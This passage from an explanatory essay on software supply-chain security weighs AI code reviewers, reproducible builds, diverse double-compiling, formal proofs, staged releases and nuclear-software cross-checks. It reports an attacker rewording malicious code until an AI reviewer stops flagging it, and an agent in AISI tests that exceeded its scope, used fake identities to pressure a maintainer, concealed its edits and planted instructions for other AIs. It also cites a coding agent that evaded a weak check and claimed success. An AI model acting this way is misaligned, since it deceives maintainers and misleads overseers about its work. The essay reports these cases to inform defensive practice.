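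An attacker can also practice against an AI reviewer. The thief could copy the company's public code into his own repository, ask Copilot to review a malicious change there, and reword the change until Copilot stops flagging it. If each version had an independent 30% chance of getting through, he would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts. He can't practice on Omar this way, because Omar would notice by the second attempt.

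### The case for AI approval

One argument for letting an AI reviewer approve changes is that the realistic alternative is sometimes no reviewer at all. At the company that doubled its output of pull requests, almost a third went without any human review by the end.

Speed is the clearest advantage. According to GitHub, a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds. Copilot could not review pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines, which few people would read carefully, but it has had no size limit since August 2026.

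An AI reviewer can also be more consistent than a human one. A team can instruct Copilot once to cover its security checklist, and Copilot will receive that instruction for every review. This matters because many human reviewers don't look for security flaws unless asked. Copilot isn't perfectly consistent, however. GitHub warns that when Copilot reviews a pull request again, it may repeat comments that people have already dismissed.

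An AI can also be the better second reviewer, even when its misses are correlated with the first reviewer's. Suppose an AI agent wrote a change and checked it, missing 30% of the flaws. A second AI reviewer that also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.5, would leave 195 of the 1,000 flaws. A person whose misses were independent would leave fewer if he missed less than 65%. In the second experiment with planted flaws, reviewers beat that figure only if the researchers had asked them to look for security flaws. If the made-up figures for the AI reviewers were right, Omar would be a better second reviewer than the AI if he were attentive, but a worse one if he weren't.

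The answer depends on how many flaws AI reviewers miss, and GitHub's documentation for Copilot code review gives no figure. Socket's claim that its AI scanner quickly caught the TanStack malware is encouraging, but it comes from the vendor, and that malware was unusually conspicuous. It is weak evidence that an AI reviewer would notice that five seconds is too short for one server's nightly backup.

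A team can get most of these benefits without counting Copilot's approval as the required review. Copilot writes the same kind of comments either way, and Omar can read them before he decides. Counting its approval means the team doesn't have to wait for Omar, which helps if he is slow, but it also removes the only other person who had to agree to the change.

It also removes a conversation. Omar can ask Dana why the timeout should be five seconds, and if she asks what worries him, he can tell her about the backup. Copilot doesn't see replies to its comments. A team can also choose a "Lite" review that covers only glaring problems, and GitHub doesn't mention requiring the deeper "Balanced" setting before Copilot approves.

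### An agent that invented supporters

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a human maintainer during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access so they could download tools. AISI found a total of 19 actions across 10 of the runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

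In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. After someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code after another GitHub user warned him that the pull request contained malware. SC Media reports that after the warning, the agent used a second account to discredit that user.

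SLSA's threat list includes one actor controlling several accounts, and this agent could create accounts faster than most people. On GitHub, though, only approvals from people with write access count toward the required number, so the fake accounts couldn't have supplied one. They could only make the change look popular, and the agent still needed to persuade a real person to approve it.

An AI reviewer with the power to approve changes would have given the agent another target. AISI found that the agent had planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, and had sent people files meant to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI doesn't report that any AI reviewer took part in the project's decision, so the incident doesn't show whether one would have done better or worse than the maintainer.

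It also can't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI isn't sure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Still, nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but concluded that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that only people's vigilance had stopped them.

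## What evidence about behavior can a pipeline add?

A company can add checks that give more direct evidence of what the monitor will do. The cheapest ones establish only that the program customers run came from the source code Omar reviewed. Tests and proofs provide evidence about the code itself, while staged releases and runtime limits can deal with faults that nobody predicted. The US Air Force combines several of these checks for its nuclear missiles and also pays an outside organization to look for sabotage.

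### Rebuilding from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, environment and instructions gets exactly the same bytes. Independent rebuilders repeat other people's builds on their own machines and publish whether the results match. Such a comparison could have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. According to SLSA, rebuilders also don't share the original pipeline's build environment, so the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack would not have affected them.

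Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, shows how far this can go. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that works on the problem across many distributions, runs a service called reproduce.debian.net. For each package, the service reads the file in which Debian recorded the original build environment, recreates that environment, builds the package again and compares the two copies. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gave these results in May 2026:

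| Part of Debian | Match, packages for standard PC processors | Match, packages for any processor |
|---|---|---|
| trixie, the current stable release | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| forky, the next release | 97.2% | 98.3% |

The security updates are a small group, so a few failures lower the percentage a lot. Only 15 of their source packages failed on PC processors, compared with 803 in trixie itself.

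Mismatches often have harmless causes, and Levsen's list of common ones starts with timestamps and the names of build folders. But until somebody explains a mismatch, nobody can rule out a backdoor. According to Reproducible Builds, Debian's release team began blocking some packages from the next release in May 2026. It blocks new packages that the service can't reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Existing packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. Debian (2026) says it will allow exceptions and hopes to need fewer over time.

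The main drawback is the work of removing harmless differences between builds. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed so far. Customers also have to trust the rebuilder, and Levsen urges others to run their own copies of the service so that nobody has to rely on his.

A match doesn't show that the source is safe. As Levsen says, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure. A rebuilder who started from one of the malicious XZ release archives, for example, would have built the same backdoor and reported a match.

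### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Rebuilders who recreate the original environment also install the original compiler, so their comparisons can't expose a compiler backdoor like Thompson's.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a practical way to detect such a compiler. Suppose the company has the source code of its compiler and a ready-made executable, which the compiler's makers produced by compiling that source with the compiler itself. The company suspects that the executable does something the source doesn't mention. It finds an unrelated compiler from another supplier and does the following:

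1. It compiles the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect executable, because the two compilers generate different machine code. But it should translate programs in the way the source describes.
2. It uses this result to compile the same source again.
3. It compares the output of step 2 with the suspect executable, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler translates its source faithfully, the two files should be identical, because both come from the same source and were translated by compilers that follow the same rules. If it has Thompson's backdoor, the files will differ, because the backdoor was in neither the source nor the unrelated compiler and so won't be in the output of step 2.

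*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves the method and demonstrates it on three compilers, including the widely used GCC. According to Wheeler, a match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, if certain assumptions hold. The unrelated compiler may have other faults, but it must not contain the same backdoor. The suspect compiler must also produce the same output every time, and the company must know exactly which source and settings its makers used to build it.

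The method can be difficult to apply if a language has only one compiler, because the company needs a second one that can compile the first one's source. The company also has to read that source afterwards, since a backdoor written openly in it would pass the comparison.

### Signed test results

Tests examine what the source code does. A test platform can sign its results in the same kind of envelope that holds provenance. Here is a simplified, made-up record for Dana's change:

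```
subject        the repository at commit 7d3f...a912
tests from     the same commit
passed         silent_server_is_reported_down
               fast_server_is_reported_up
failed         none
signed by      the company's test platform
```

This shows that two named tests passed on a named revision. It is better evidence than an ordinary GitHub status check because forging it would require the platform's key, while anyone with write access can set a status check by default. The platform has to keep that key away from the tests. A test runs the code it is testing, so malicious code in a pull request could otherwise steal the key and sign its own passing result.

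Neither test covers the server that is slow during its nightly backup. To write a test for that case, someone would have had to think of the backup first, and they would then probably have chosen a longer timeout.

This problem gets worse when an agent writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the agent assumes that a healthy server always answers within five seconds. It sets the timeout to five seconds and writes a test in which a healthy server answers after two. The test passes, but it shows only that the code agrees with the agent's assumption. A signature from the test platform makes the result harder to forge, but the test still doesn't check whether a healthy server can take longer than five seconds.

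*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that a coding agent writing security software got around a weak check and then claimed success. Tests written by people also have gaps. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines real bugs that open-source projects merged and later fixed, and finds cases in which the project's own tests gave the same results for the buggy and corrected code.

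A team can make agent-written tests more informative. It can run the tests from the main branch against the new code, so that the agent can't weaken them in the same pull request. It can have somebody else write tests from the task description without seeing the agent's code. It can also use mutation testing, which means breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. For example, if a tool changed the monitor's timeout from 5 to 7, both tests in the record above would probably still pass, which would show that neither checks the exact number.

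### What a formal proof establishes

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test checks one case at a time. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do. A person or a tool then constructs a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies every step. Such proofs are still possible for particular programs despite Rice's theorem.

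The value of the proof depends on the specification. Consider two properties the company might prove about the monitor:

- **The alarm property:** the monitor reports a server as down if and only if the server has been silent for five seconds.
- **The network property:** the monitor sends data only to the servers on its list and to the company's alert address.

Version 2.4 has both properties. Version 2.4.1, with the thief's line, still has the alarm property, so a company that proved only the alarm property could ship the thief's line with a valid proof. Requiring a proof of the network property would expose the line, because no valid proof could exist for a program that sends the list somewhere else. Neither property rules out the false alarm every night.

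CompCert and seL4 show what this kind of proof can achieve. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code allows. That removes many compiler bugs, but CompCert will still translate a bug in the source into machine code. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. They then extended the proofs to confidentiality and integrity, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains. Like the network property, these limit where information can go. The first seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including the time to develop the methods and tools. It assumed that the hardware works correctly.

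In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy the customer has chosen, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The customer's own checker verifies the proof against the program. If the thief alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy. The customer can therefore establish that the program obeys that one policy without knowing who wrote it, which she can't do with a signature.

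### When proved software fails

Proofs also depend on software and specifications that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program with a correctness proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. AI agents produced the proof (Bowne and Spindler, 2026, *Formally Verified Code*). The attempt used Claude to help with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

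According to the results that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, in a way that the specification didn't cover. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program relies on. The proof held up where it applied, but a user of the program would have been exposed to both bugs.

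The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An honest developer is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. It matters more if the proof comes from an attacker, or from an agent that keeps trying proofs until the checker accepts one.

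Errors in the specification are harder to catch, because the checker has nothing to compare the specification with. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It said that two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, and one was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete. Cryspen had said that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. The two companies were in a bitter dispute by then, so Symbolic Software's account is hardly neutral. But the two statements are partly compatible, because code can exactly match a specification that is wrong.

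### Can AI agents write the proofs?

The best argument against proofs has always been the effort they take, and AI may reduce it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models solved 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, a language with a lot of proof automation, 44.2% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean. A problem counts as solved here if any of the models solved it, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) makes clear. The best single model for Verus, GPT-5, solved 30.9%.

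Agents have improved since then. *VeriBench* (2026) cites research in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved nearly all of CLEVER, another set of Lean problems. The research also found bugs in benchmark specifications. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave Claude Code whole lemmas (the smaller results that make up a large proof) and reports better results than specialized proving systems. By contrast, in March 2026 *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* showed language models still failing on a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

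Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (August 2026) tests agents on writing both code and proofs for repositories with several connected modules, and concludes that current agents "still fall short." I wouldn't rely on that shortfall lasting long. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, so length alone may no longer be much of an obstacle.

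However, mathematicians already agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, while nobody has written down everything the monitor should do. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes defects that its agents' proofs did not catch, including an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that worked correctly for only one set of parameters. Another defect, a mix-up in the order of a key derivation, passed every proof the tools required. The paper says of one defect that the proof was correct but the relevant property "had never been specified."

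If an agent writes both the specification and the code, the specification can contain the agent's misunderstanding, just as its tests can. But a specification can be much shorter than the program and change less often. Dana and Omar could agree on the network property once and keep it in a file the agent can't edit. An agent could then rewrite the monitor a hundred times, and the checker would reject every version for which the agent couldn't prove that data goes only to permitted addresses. This seems to me the most promising use of proofs for agent-written code, because people can concentrate on reviewing one sentence instead of hurrying through a hundred changes.

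Some companies already use proofs in production. According to Lean (2026), AWS has deployed a component that adds carefully measured random noise to shared data to protect privacy. The component has more than 12,000 lines of proof and, in one test, runs over twice as fast as a comparable library. Users still have to trust the tool that extracts the code from Lean. Microsoft has rewritten its core cryptographic library in Rust and is applying Lean to it by translating the Rust code into Lean.

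### Staged release

A company can also release a new version to a few machines and watch what happens before installing it everywhere. CrowdStrike adopted this approach for its detection patterns after the 2024 outage.

Suppose a fault appears at random with probability 0.001 per machine per day, and the company tries the new version on 500 machines for two days. That gives 1,000 machine-days. The chance that the fault doesn't appear on any of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

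1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To raise this to 95%, the company would need about 3,000 machine-days, which means waiting six days instead of two.

If the two days pass without a failure, the company still can't conclude that there is no fault. A fault that makes each machine fail with a probability of 0.003 per day would have about a 5% chance of staying hidden through 1,000 machine-days, but would cause about 30 failures a day across 10,000 machines.

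The calculation assumes that the fault occurs at random. The table shows how the same two-day trial performs on other kinds of fault, assuming each of the 500 machines belongs to a different customer chosen at random.

| Fault | Chance that it appears during the trial |
|---|---|
| Random, 1 in 1,000 per machine per day | 63% |
| Random, 1 in 10,000 per machine per day | 10% |
| A false alarm every night for the 1% of customers whose backup slows a server down | 99% |
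| A backdoor that does nothing until a date next month | 0% |

The third row is Dana's mistake. The test suite, review, signature and provenance all failed to reveal it, but a trial probably would on the first night, when an engineer gets woken up and complains. For honest mistakes, a staged release may be the most worthwhile of these additions. However, the delay it causes can be dangerous if the release fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about, and the customers in the trial bear the risk for everyone else.

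The backdoor in the last row cannot appear unless the trial lasts until the chosen date, however many machines the company adds. SUNBURST's delay of up to two weeks would easily have outlasted this trial. Even a fault that appears immediately can go unnoticed. The thief's line in version 2.4.1 would run on all 500 machines from the first day without causing any complaints. To catch it, the company would have to compare the new version's network connections with the old version's and ask about the new address.

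### Runtime limits

The company can block that connection instead of watching for it. A firewall rule could let the monitor contact only the servers on its list and the alert address. The firewall would enforce the same network property while the monitor runs, so nobody would have to prove anything about the monitor's code. When version 2.4.1 tries to send the list to the thief, the firewall blocks the connection and logs the attempt.

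The limit works just as well against a delayed backdoor: if malicious code activates after six months, the firewall still blocks its connections. SolarWinds' customers had similar protection if their Orion servers had no internet access.

A limit can't block anything the program needs to do its job. The monitor has to be able to report on servers, so a malicious version could report that everything is fine while an intruder shuts the servers down. Somebody also has to work out what the program needs and update the list when that changes. If a pull request can change both the monitor and the firewall rule, the thief can add his address to the rule.

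The limiting mechanism can be very simple. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) suggests placing a small device between a weapon's main processor and the functions that ready the weapon for use. The device's only job is to monitor a regular "keep alive" message from the processor and switch those functions off if the message stops. This makes it much easier to check than the main software, which may be too complicated to prove reliable.

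### How the Air Force checks nuclear weapon software

The same manual, which the Air Force revised in 2022, sets out a process called nuclear safety cross-check analysis. It applies to software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal, such as a command to arm or launch a nuclear weapon or to make it safe again, and to any other software that shares memory with such a program. The aim is to ensure that the software does what it should when authorized "and nothing else." The analysis looks for deliberate faults as well as accidental ones, whereas a less demanding evaluation, for software with less influence over the weapon, assumes that any faults are accidental.

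These are some of its rules:

- The checkers belong to a different organization from the developers, with separate management and funding. The developers can't hire a former checker for at least three years.
- The checkers write their own procedures for finding sabotage and don't show them to the developers. When they report a fault, the report must not reveal which procedure found it.
- They examine the source code itself, including any code that a tool generated, and it has to be easy for them to audit.
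- They get their compilers and other tools from the original suppliers where possible. They should then rebuild the software and compare the result with the delivered version bit for bit.
- They run the final checks on hardware equivalent to the real weapon system's.
- If they find signs of sabotage, they report them directly to the Air Force's nuclear safety office.

Several of these rules address weaknesses in ordinary pipelines. The rebuild would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Keeping the procedures secret prevents a dishonest developer or an AI agent from writing code to fit the tests, and prevents the thief from practicing against them as he could against Copilot.

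The manual also has rules that make the software easier to examine, though most commercial programs would break them. Developers normally have to use Ada, C or C++, and the program can't contain unused code, change its own instructions or request more memory after it has started.

The checkers can use testing, demonstration, inspection or analysis, and the Air Force doesn't require a formal proof. All four methods can miss faults, and the manual gives no figures for how many they find or miss. I would treat the result as a very thorough search by people with good reasons to look hard, which provides far more evidence about behavior than a signature does but doesn't rule out remaining faults.

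Peraton does this work for the Minuteman III missile. Washington Technology's *Peraton awarded $360M ICBM software check contract* (2021) reports that the Air Force gave it an 18-year contract without competition, worth up to $360.4 million, or an average of $20 million a year. The government's description of the contract, reproduced in HigherGov's *FA820721D1001*, covers both the cross-check analysis and the less demanding evaluation. Federal Compass' *Nuclear Software Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA)/Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE)* lists $49.3 million in obligations so far, or 14% of the maximum. Northrop Grumman has held a $99.1 million contract for similar work, according to AFCEA's *Northrop to Test Nuclear Missile Software*.

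### Could such checks keep pace with agents?

The Air Force manual forbids continuous delivery for nuclear critical software because putting changes into use as soon as they pass automated tests would bypass the independent checkers. The checkers also have to examine a complete release, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. When developers modify certified software, the checkers must analyze both the change and every component that connects to that software.

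At the company that doubled its pull requests, 100 active developers would open about 4,400 a month. No organization could do a cross-check analysis of each one. Checking complete releases would require fewer analyses, but each release would contain thousands of changes, and people would still have to understand the code.

The checkers could use AI agents to read faster, but their independence would then depend partly on which agents they chose. If the developers and the checkers used the same language model, they could overlook the same flaw even with separate offices, managers and budgets. The manual requires technical independence, but its detailed rules cover organizations, staff, tools and data, and the Air Force wrote them before coding agents were in common use.

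The manual allows developers to use continuous delivery to quickly update the parts of a weapon system's software that aren't nuclear critical, if they keep those parts separate from the critical ones. The critical software can send status information over a one-way connection, but it can't accept data or commands from the software that changes often. The independent checkers review this separation and the release process, and automated tests then run on every release.

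A company could organize the monitor in a similar way, at much lower cost, by letting agents change it every day while keeping the firewall rule, the production passwords and the release workflow in a separate repository that they can't write to. That repository might change only a few times a year, so Omar and Priya would have time to examine each change properly. An agent then couldn't make the monitor send the server list to a stranger, though it could still set a bad timeout that wakes an engineer at three in the morning.
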